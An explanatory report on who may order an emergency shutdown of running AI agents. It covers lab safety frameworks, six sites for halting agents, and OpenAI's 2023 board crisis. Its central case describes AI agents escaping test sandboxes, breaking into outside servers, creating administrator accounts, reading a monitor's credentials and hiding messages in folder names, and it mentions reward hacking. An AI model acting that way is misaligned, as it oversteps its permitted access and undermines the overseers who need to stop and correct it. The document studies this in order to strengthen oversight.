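# Who holds the authority to trigger an AI emergency shutdown

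## What an emergency shutdown is and what authority over it consists of

An emergency shutdown means halting all or part of a running AI system because it is causing serious harm or is about to. Journalists and legislators usually call the means of doing so a "kill switch". The subject has become pressing because companies now run AI models as agents. A program connects the model to tools such as a browser, a command line or a set of company accounts, and the model works through a long task with little supervision, sometimes alongside hundreds of other agents. An agent that goes wrong can alter or damage real systems. The authority to trigger a shutdown is the right to decide whether to stop it. This authority consists of several separate rights, which different people can hold, and the person entitled to give the order often cannot carry it out.

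An incident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows how much authority over an emergency shutdown can matter. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct access to the internet. The agents got out through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that the sandboxes could reach. Between 10 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, and ran their own code on 41 of its servers. The research institute METR counted about 700 agents in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

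OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Its monitoring tool raised an alert on Sunday 19 July at 12:03 UTC, just after five in the morning in San Francisco, after the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal systems. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account for themselves.

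It is not clear who was entitled to stop them at that hour. The engineers on call could see the alert, the researchers who had started the runs knew what they were for, and the executives could weigh the loss of the work against the danger. The law professor Oren Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that Hugging Face had earlier detected and stopped the intrusion on its own side without knowing where it came from. But Hugging Face had no say over machines at OpenAI. In its plan of action after the incident, OpenAI promised to "clarify decision rights" for such cases, including the rights to pause or terminate activity, isolate systems and approve their restoration. That suggests its staff did not know for certain in July who held these rights.

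### How a shutdown differs from a pause, a withheld release and a rollback

A company can hold a model back without shutting anything down. It can pause development, meaning it stops training or improving the model. It can also withhold a release, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it delayed its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions the delay. Or it can roll back to an older version. Perez records that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rolled back the training of its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after it found reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training by unintended means.

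In each of these cases, the main danger is what the model might do later, and people can usually take days to decide. In an emergency shutdown, the harm grows while they deliberate. At Hugging Face, the agents went from a single compromised process to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

Stopping a running model can be a shutdown whether or not the public has access to it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI had paused the model, as it explained the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. That was a shutdown, because the model was running and acting on an outside system. A single incident can also call for several measures. After 19 July, OpenAI stopped the test runs, which was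 a shutdown, and then delayed the training of its most advanced models, which was a pause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists both measures.

The leading developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which state what dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind include commitments to delay development or withhold deployment, but by Perez's reading, none of them provides for halting a model that is already running.

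### The decision rights

A decision right is a recognised power over one part of the decision. For a shutdown there are six to allocate:

- recommending, which means telling whoever is in charge that the system should stop;
- ordering the shutdown, the power that makes a person or body a trigger holder;
- confirming, where an order takes effect only once somebody else has agreed to it;
- vetoing, or blocking an order that somebody else has given;
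- carrying out the order at the controls;
- allowing the halted system to run again, known as restart authority.

Older industries routinely divide these rights among different people. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, and to authorize the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order one. Before that, as Perez explains, the worker best placed to notice the danger had only a federal right to refuse work that he reasonably believed could kill or seriously injure him. On railways, a passenger may raise the alarm, while drivers and controllers check it and co-ordinate the stop with other trains on the line.

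Failing to separate these rights in writing causes trouble in practice. On 27 June, three weeks before the alert described above, OpenAI's monitoring detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a security evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff then "advised" that nobody needed to stop the run, which describes a recommendation, but Axios writes that they "determined" it, which describes a decision. OpenAI does not name anyone above the on-call staff who considered the advice and accepted it.

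Four kinds of holder come up often in AI. The board of directors appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and answers for the company as a whole. The chief executive runs the company and can normally give orders to everyone who works there. A safety officer is an employee whose job is to judge how dangerous the company's systems are, though the title, seniority and powers vary between firms. A regulator is a public body outside the company, with whatever powers the law gives it. None of them is likely to be watching when an alert arrives, so the staff on call should be counted as a fifth kind. At OpenAI, paged responders are now allowed to end an experiment after the most severe alerts, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety practice.

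### Authority and the capacity to stop

The right to order a shutdown is of little use without the capacity to stop, that is, the technical means to carry out the order. Perez's theory centres on this gap between right and capacity. He analyses any arrangement for stopping a machine along four dimensions. Technical affordances are the kinds of interruption that are physically possible, how fast they work and what damage they cause. Interruption authority is who may stop what, and whose objections they may override. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies a stop, and a rule that specifies this evidence in advance sets a trigger condition. Epistemic standing is whose knowledge counts, for instance whether anyone must respond to a warning from a customer or a junior engineer.

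Anyone can see danger on an escalator, and anyone is allowed to press the emergency button, which stops it. With AI agents, the body with the legal authority to order a shutdown may lack the means to carry it out, and the person who sees the danger may have neither the authority nor the means.

A shutdown can go further than ordered when the company lacks the capacity to carry out the order as given. On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, which it had, or at least asserted, the authority to do. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

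A person can also have the capacity to stop a system without the authority to do so. An engineer with the right password can end a run in seconds but may hesitate, not knowing whether the job allows it. The system itself can also threaten people's capacity to stop it. By the evening of 19 July, UTC, OpenAI's agents held administrator access to part of the infrastructure they were running on, and had read credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. Perez concludes that a stop must rely on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get around.

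### Six places to halt a running agent

The model is separate from the program that runs it, so such controls could sit in more than one place. When a model "sends an email", it only produces a request, and the program, which holds the account password, sends the email. The two often run on machines belonging to different firms: the provider, which operates the model, and the deployer, which puts it to use. Perez identifies six places where someone can interrupt the combined system.

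| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there achieves | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | The model produces no new output | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The program loses access to a tool | The program may retry, switch tools or find another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | The program shuts down | The program can start again elsewhere; the model still serves other users |
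| The model's servers | Model provider | The model answers no more requests | The program, with its tool calls already under way |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Access to processors ends | Chips already sold, since export controls govern their purchase and not their operation |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The equipment there goes dead | Anything running at another location |

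Cutting the power may also destroy logs that investigators would need afterwards. No halt at any of the six reverses actions the agent has completed, such as sending messages, making payments or changing records.

OpenAI's experience in July shows that a stop at one point may achieve little. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked Artifactory out of service, the company took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It rebuilt Artifactory, which wiped the agents' message board, and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed the security evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way through Artifactory to the internet and had started a second message board by hiding notes in folder names. OpenAI had repaired Artifactory, but the models that had learned to abuse it were still in use. Perez acknowledges that the agents' communication channel was a further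 site, missing from his list of six. None of the forty laws, standards and company policies he surveyed provides for a halt at several sites at once.

Some experts consider the technical side easy, at least on a small scale. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall interviews Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who thinks a local cut-off is probably trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He considers a worldwide cut-off almost impossible. He is surely right that unplugging a cable is easy, but someone has to know which cable to unplug. OpenAI owned the machines in question and began stopping runs on 19 July, but did not report every workload of that family of models shut down until 23 July. On 29 July it shut down another version it had found still running.

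Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if none came. In a dead-man design like this, a system stops when an expected signal or renewal fails to arrive, so it shuts down if nobody acts.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers shutdown from the point of view of an official who has to issue an order. It describes a series of "intervention levels", from hardware and buildings up to software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who hold the technical control and may not include the AI system's developer. Within a level, the action can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or many,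 and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader actions are likely to affect more bystanders.

So deciding how much to stop often also means deciding whom to contact. If a criminal misuses a commercial model, the company that sells access may only need to block an account. If an agent has escaped its test environment without its owner's knowledge, several firms may need to coordinate broader measures. Feldgoise and colleagues would have officials answer questions that are hard to start on at short notice: where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how anyone will verify that it worked.

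### Missed stops and false stops

People who hold the authority can make two kinds of error. A missed stop is an emergency in which nobody orders a shutdown, or somebody orders it too late. A false stop is a shutdown that no emergency justified.

Perez shows that even an escalator's stop button carries two risks: that nobody will press it in an emergency, and that someone will press it when there is none. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority had chosen not to publicise its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

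The decision of 27 June looks like a failure to stop a run that should have been stopped. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", though nobody knows whether ending it would have protected Hugging Face. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models on 12 June may have been unwarranted. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. The public still cannot tell whether the withdrawal was justified, because the government disclosed no specific finding.

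Both errors look more avoidable in hindsight than they were. In Hall's article, Nitzberg worries that people may have to decide before they have all the information. In that case, even a careful trigger holder will order some stops that prove unnecessary.

Most safeguards against either error, an unnecessary shutdown or a failure to shut down, make the other more likely. A two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to approve a shutdown, prevents a single malicious or panicky employee from halting a service, but if the second person is asleep, the agents keep working. A temporary stop, which lapses after a set time unless someone more senior extends it, lets one person act first and limits the harm from a mistake. How much it limits the harm depends on what the system is doing. Stopping a test run loses a few hours, but abruptly halting a chemical plant can release the gas its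 operators were trying to contain.

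## Who can order a shutdown inside the leading AI companies

The leading AI companies publish rules in their frontier safety frameworks on who may approve a new model, but they publish very little on who may stop one that is already running. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a year older, but OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that it "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks.

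At all three companies, staff test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and write up the results and the planned safeguards. Someone senior then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The companies divide the decision rights as follows.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Internal specialists, who draft a Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group | Not stated |
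| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Who can overrule | Not stated, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve certain decisions | The board | Not stated |
| What the board does | Learns of decisions afterwards; approves changes to the policy | Reviews decisions through its Safety and Security Committee; may reverse them | Not stated |
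| Who stands in for an absent decider | Not stated | The chief executive's designee, if there is one | Not stated |
| Whether a running model is covered | Only by a general freedom to pause deployment | Partly, through an incident response plan | Only by a review of the risk assessment after an incident |

Most of these rights concern approval. A right to approve a release protects people even when nobody uses it, because the model stays unreleased until somebody signs. But a running model keeps running until somebody shuts it down, so an absent chief executive with no stand-in is a much bigger problem for a shutdown than for a release.

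### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member responsible for putting the company's Responsible Scaling Policy into practice. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, and decides what the policy means in doubtful cases. The officer and the chief executive together make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is good enough and on the plans that depend on it.

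If both signatures are necessary, the officer can block a release by refusing to sign. But Anthropic does not explain what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree, or who appoints and dismisses the officer. The officer is also an employee, and a chief executive can normally overrule an employee. Requiring both to agree suits a shutdown less well than a release, because the model keeps running if the officer wants to stop it and the chief executive does not.

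Other staff can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. Complaints about the officer's conduct go to at least one board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to tell the board if it confirms a breach that creates a serious safety risk. These rules protect an engineer who thinks a decision was wrong, but they do not give the engineer any right to stop a system during the investigation.

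The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses some of the company's directors. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report assessing its models. The chief executive and the officer approve each report before sending it to the Trust and the board. In April 2026, the Trust gained the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026, log of changes).

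The Trust has a veto in one situation. Anthropic may justify going ahead with a model mainly on the grounds that other developers' models already pose similar dangers, so its own adds little risk. The company calls this a marginal risk analysis. When a decision relies heavily on such an argument, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The Trust can therefore hold up a model by withholding its approval, but the policy gives it no right to order a halt.

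According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay a model only in particular circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own.

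Outside those circumstances, Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. The argument about competitors has some force when the company is deciding whether to train a more powerful model, but much less when a model is damaging somebody's computers, since a rival's recklessness is no reason to let the damage continue. But the change weakens the position of anyone inside the company who wants to stop. A safety officer can point to a duty to pause and ask why the company is ignoring it, but has to persuade the company when pausing is optional.

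### OpenAI's advisory group and its board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. It reviews test results, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and makes recommendations to OpenAI Leadership, the framework's term for the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms. It makes all the final decisions and may do so without consulting the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster".

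The chief executive can order a shutdown without waiting for a committee to meet, which is an advantage in an emergency. But if the chief executive hesitates or cannot be reached, the group cannot order the shutdown itself. OpenAI's framework mentions a designee, which is closer to naming a stand-in than anything in the other two frameworks, but OpenAI does not require the chief executive to designate anyone in advance, and nobody takes over automatically.

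The framework has a fast track for risks of severe harm that develop quickly. OpenAI can ask the group to deal with a report urgently, and the group's chair should work with the leadership on an "immediate reaction as needed". The fast track has no deadline and no rule for what happens if the leadership fails to answer. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did nothing on that scale, so it is doubtful that the fast track would have applied to them. In the same version of the framework, the company gave safety drills a lower priority because it preferred to test its safeguards continuously.

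The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership. Under the framework, the committee can see how the company makes safety decisions, review those decisions, and require reports and information from the leadership. The full board has the power to reverse a decision or order a different course.

The committee's power to block a model has a separate legal basis. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require further safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This power concerns releases, as the framework does, but it is stronger than the one in the framework, and OpenAI cannot remove it just by revising its own policy because it made the commitment to public officials.

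OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to show how it complies with Californian and European law, describes the committee as part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In the European Union, a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is responsible for compliance, and its directors oversee the most serious risks there. The company does not say whether those directors could have a model switched off in Europe against the wishes of OpenAI's chief executive.

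A board that can reverse decisions could presumably also order a shutdown. But directors have other jobs, and they depend on management to tell them what is happening and to carry out their decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make the dismissal last.

### Google DeepMind's unnamed decision-makers

Google DeepMind discloses the least about who decides. Before it releases a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds, the "appropriate governance function", which the company never identifies, must find the remaining risk acceptable. The same applies to high-risk uses inside the company once a model is good enough at AI research or at evading oversight. The governance section, new in this version, is a single paragraph in which the company says it has clearly allocated responsibilities and has escalation procedures.

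*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a reviewer at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, criticises the section for omitting who is responsible for which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. Readers need these details to identify who can order a shutdown.

According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models, and an AGI Futures Council includes senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI as capable as a person across most tasks. According to Google DeepMind (2025), a Responsibility and Safety Council monitors emerging risks, reviews safety assessments and puts safeguards in place.

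One of Google's named bodies clearly decides on releases, but the company has not linked any of them to halting a running model. It may well have clear internal rules, since it has long run services for billions of people and its framework mentions round-the-clock incident response as one possible security measure. But outsiders cannot check whether an engineer on night duty may switch off a misbehaving Gemini model without contacting someone first.

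### Whether the frameworks cover a model that is already running

Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed contain binding requirements on stopping. The frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI deal mainly with development and release. OpenAI gives at least an outline of a procedure for halting a model in operation, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not set one out.

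Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even where the policy does not oblige it to. Pausing the deployment of a model already in use would shut it down, at least for its users, so the statement covers a shutdown. But it does not create a procedure, because Anthropic has not specified a trigger condition, a time limit or a person responsible.

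Google DeepMind monitors its models after release, and incidents may lead it to revise a model's risk assessment or its safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. Its governance function reviews any important change to the safety case. The company also promises periodic risk assessments of models whose situational awareness and stealth might let them undermine human control. If it finds the risk of using such a model internally to be unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. A bad enough finding would presumably lead the company to withdraw the model, but this process takes weeks, and OpenAI's agents needed less than a day.

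OpenAI has gone further in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. A report may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether it is a safety incident, judge its severity and notify the right teams. Response teams then investigate and, if necessary, act "to mitigate and contain incidents". Containing an agent will often mean stopping it, so the plan also covers running systems.

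OpenAI does not publish who on a response team may order a shutdown, whether that person needs permission, or what happens if the researchers who own the experiment object. The plan was in place in May, yet after the July attack OpenAI promised to clarify who held the decision rights. Either the plan did not settle this, or the people on duty did not know that it did.

OpenAI's later rule that paged responders may end an experiment after the most severe alerts is more useful here than anything in the three frameworks. It specifies who may act and on what evidence, and it gives the authority to people who are on call. But it covers only experiments. Halting a model that serves the public would interrupt many customers' work, and the frameworks don't specify which employee may do that on their own authority. Without a specific rule, the company's ordinary hierarchy applies. The chief executive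 can order a shutdown, and anyone else needs delegated authority or must count on the chief executive to approve the decision afterward.

Companies have been clearer about how their models should respond to a shutdown order than about who can give one. In September 2026, Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. Anthropic has a similar rule for its models. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) approve of both rules but point out that they leave open who has the authority to order a shutdown, and that someone must still decide to use it.

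### How the frameworks score on governance

These gaps are common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI had rated such frameworks before. One of the four groups of criteria, risk governance, covers decision-making, advisers who can challenge decisions, auditing, board oversight, risk culture and openness.

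The median score for governance was 20%. A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on each criterion would score 75%. That gap of 55 percentage points was the widest of the four groups. It is encouraging in one respect. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks of advanced AI, but writing down who decides what takes no scientific breakthrough, and for most of the criteria at least one developer has already made a fair attempt.

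The median score was zero for having an executive whose job is to manage risk. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% because they mentioned a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Their scores measure whether a company has written down a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good or whether the company keeps it. The owners of all three frameworks have since published new governance documents. The study was also not designed to measure readiness for an emergency. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and its policy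 still contains no shutdown procedure.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which every developer states publicly who inside the organisation can stop a system, not just recommend a stop or request a delay. A proper answer names the person who owns the decision and gives the date the arrangement took effect. It also includes a number that others can verify, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge, and describes a stop that somebody has used or tested while independent observers watched. A company that has never tried its stop should say so.

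The frameworks would fail this test. Anthropic's names a post, OpenAI's names a group, and Google DeepMind's names neither. None of the three companies reports having rehearsed a shutdown. Requiring a named individual may be too strict, because people go on holiday and change jobs, and a rota of named duty officers would work better in an emergency at night. The requirement for a tested stop is harder to dismiss, because a drill would have shown before July whether OpenAI's on-call staff knew what they were allowed to do.

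### What the companies did in 2026

Companies stopped or slowed their own systems in 2026, but the public record seldom shows which person or body decided. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model. The company had found that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reached what it called a critical threshold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

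The Preparedness Framework is meant for cases like this. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. At that point OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be strong enough. The Safety Advisory Group should recommend what to do, and the chief executive or a designee should decide. OpenAI has not said who made the decision in August, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group recommended the slowdown, whether the chief executive accepted its advice or went beyond it, or whether the board's committee had to intervene.

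A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Senior staff on other teams took over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The Next Web notes that no single team now has a full view of the risks, but cautions that the timing does not prove the two decisions are connected. Dividing the work by subject may do no harm when a new model is reviewed, since each specialist can report on a part, but it could delay the response to an incident. Someone has to take charge before the cause is known, because an agent that escapes from its test environment may look at first like a network fault, then like an intrusion, and only later like a model that has slipped out of control.

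Responders began the work of stopping OpenAI's test runs on 19 July. The bodies that the framework sets up to assess catastrophic risk became involved afterwards, when the company reviewed its practices and decided what to delay.

Anthropic's record is also unclear. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about development, which would include one like the rollback of Mythos Preview's training in February. But neither the policy nor its change log mentions the rollback, so they do not show whether the officer ordered it, approved it or heard about it later from the researchers. In June the company withdrew two models from all its users in response to an order from the US government.

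The authority to halt a model is of little use unless someone is watching closely enough to use it. Anthropic also had incidents in which no one at the company was in a position to decide whether to halt a model. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and broken into the live systems of real organisations.

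### What outside evaluators can do

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, committed their companies to giving third-party evaluators permanent access of the kind employees have. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said this was the right direction but wanted to work out the details. In October Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with six METR staff members. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

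Embedded evaluators can report their findings and recommend a shutdown, but they cannot order, confirm or veto one. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that an outsider can only "ask, warn or publish" at most AI companies.

The right to publish still lets evaluators put pressure on a company. A chief executive who ignores a warning from METR knows that the public may read about it, and that could be enough to change a decision about releasing a model next month. But publishing is too slow to stop an agent that is already outside the company's control. An evaluator who notices one can only do what any employee can: call whoever is on duty and hope that person has the authority to act.

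Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies eventually sign contracts giving an outsider the power to order a shutdown, and that legislators later make the arrangement binding. They note that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks. For now, they ask only that each company publish who holds which power. A company could do that right away, without waiting for its competitors or revealing anything about its models.

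## What the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman shows

A company can publish exactly who may stop its systems, but a decision to stop them may still be reversed. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors exercised their clear legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and most of them were leaving the board. Commentators have cited the episode as evidence that no board could switch off a valuable AI system.

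OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman but soon lost the practical power to sustain its decision. That power depends on other people cooperating for as long as the decision needs to last. Whether an AI shutdown would fail in the same way depends on whose cooperation it needs, and for how long.

### Who controlled OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it restructured to raise money from investors through a company that the nonprofit controlled. Investors in this "capped-profit" company could earn only up to a fixed limit, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. In a statement published on the day of the dismissal (OpenAI, 2023), the board described the nonprofit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". Most directors were independent, and the independent directors held no shares.

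Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified in Musk v. Altman that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Elon Musk, an early funder, had sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. Much of what the public knows about the dismissal comes from that case. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*). Those claims were about the mission and the money, so the verdict does not settle whether the board was right about Altman.

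The board governed OpenAI mainly through its chief executive. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, explained that a nonprofit's directors oversee its officers rather than manage the organisation themselves, and that choosing and judging the chief executive is one of their most important jobs. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* likewise identifies the ability to replace Altman as the board's main leverage. On paper the directors could do more. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, OpenAI's charter gave Helen Toner, a director and a researcher at Georgetown University, the power to halt its work on artificial general intelligence. Less than two months before the dismissal, Platformer's writer asked her on stage whether she would really use that power. She demurred, though he admits that he worded the question badly.

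Microsoft and the staff had no vote on the board, but OpenAI could hardly operate without them. Microsoft supplied much of its computing power and had invested some $13 billion. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a court filing in which Musk's lawyers said the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft 49% of the profits, up to a cap that began at $60 billion, and rights to all of OpenAI's intellectual property except artificial general intelligence. Employees also held shares, and during the crisis OpenAI's chief operating officer put the cost of buying them out at $25 billion, or $29 billion with the vested shares of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director.

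### The dismissal and the return, day by day

Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members, three of them independent: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. At their request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

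On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and chaired the board.

The board announced the decision on a Friday, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors in their duties. It gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He quit that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) mentions three more departures, including the director of research. Microsoft heard only at the last minute, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later said he was "very stunned",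 according to Techzine.

Accounts of that weekend differ. Altman has maintained that he was going to accept the dismissal until other people fought back. According to the New Yorker's investigation, quoted at length in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, he flew home on the Friday and set up a "sort of government-in-exile", with more than twelve hours of calls a day. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

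The directors were also talking to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy with the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that Toner seemed the keenest. The Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner publicly denied initiating the call with Anthropic and said Sutskever was wrong about the others' support. Both agree that the call took place, and Sutskever said the discussions were extremely brief.

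At a meeting with the board, executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought that would be true only in extreme circumstances, and not in this case.

Fortune (2023) reported that Murati had moved to rehire Altman. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and said in a statement that it "firmly stands by its decision". Early on Monday, Murati texted Altman that things looked "very bad" for his return. He asked why, in that case, the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. Although the board had appointed him, Shear began by distancing himself from the way it had acted. He promised to investigate its handling of the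 dismissal, which he said had "seriously damaged our trust", according to PYMNTS.

On Monday 20 November, employees published a letter demanding that the board appoint two new independent directors, reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then resign in full. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary under the two men, and that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the text. OODA Loop reported a first count of 505 signatures. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Venture capitalists who had invested in OpenAI supported the demands.

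Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had proposed the dismissal, also signed, three days after the board announced it. He later testified that he changed sides because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed".

On Tuesday the board agreed to rehire Altman, and he formally returned on 29 November. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined. According to California Insider, Altman's conditions had included removing the old directors and vetting the new ones with Nadella's approval.

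### Whether the dismissal was about safety

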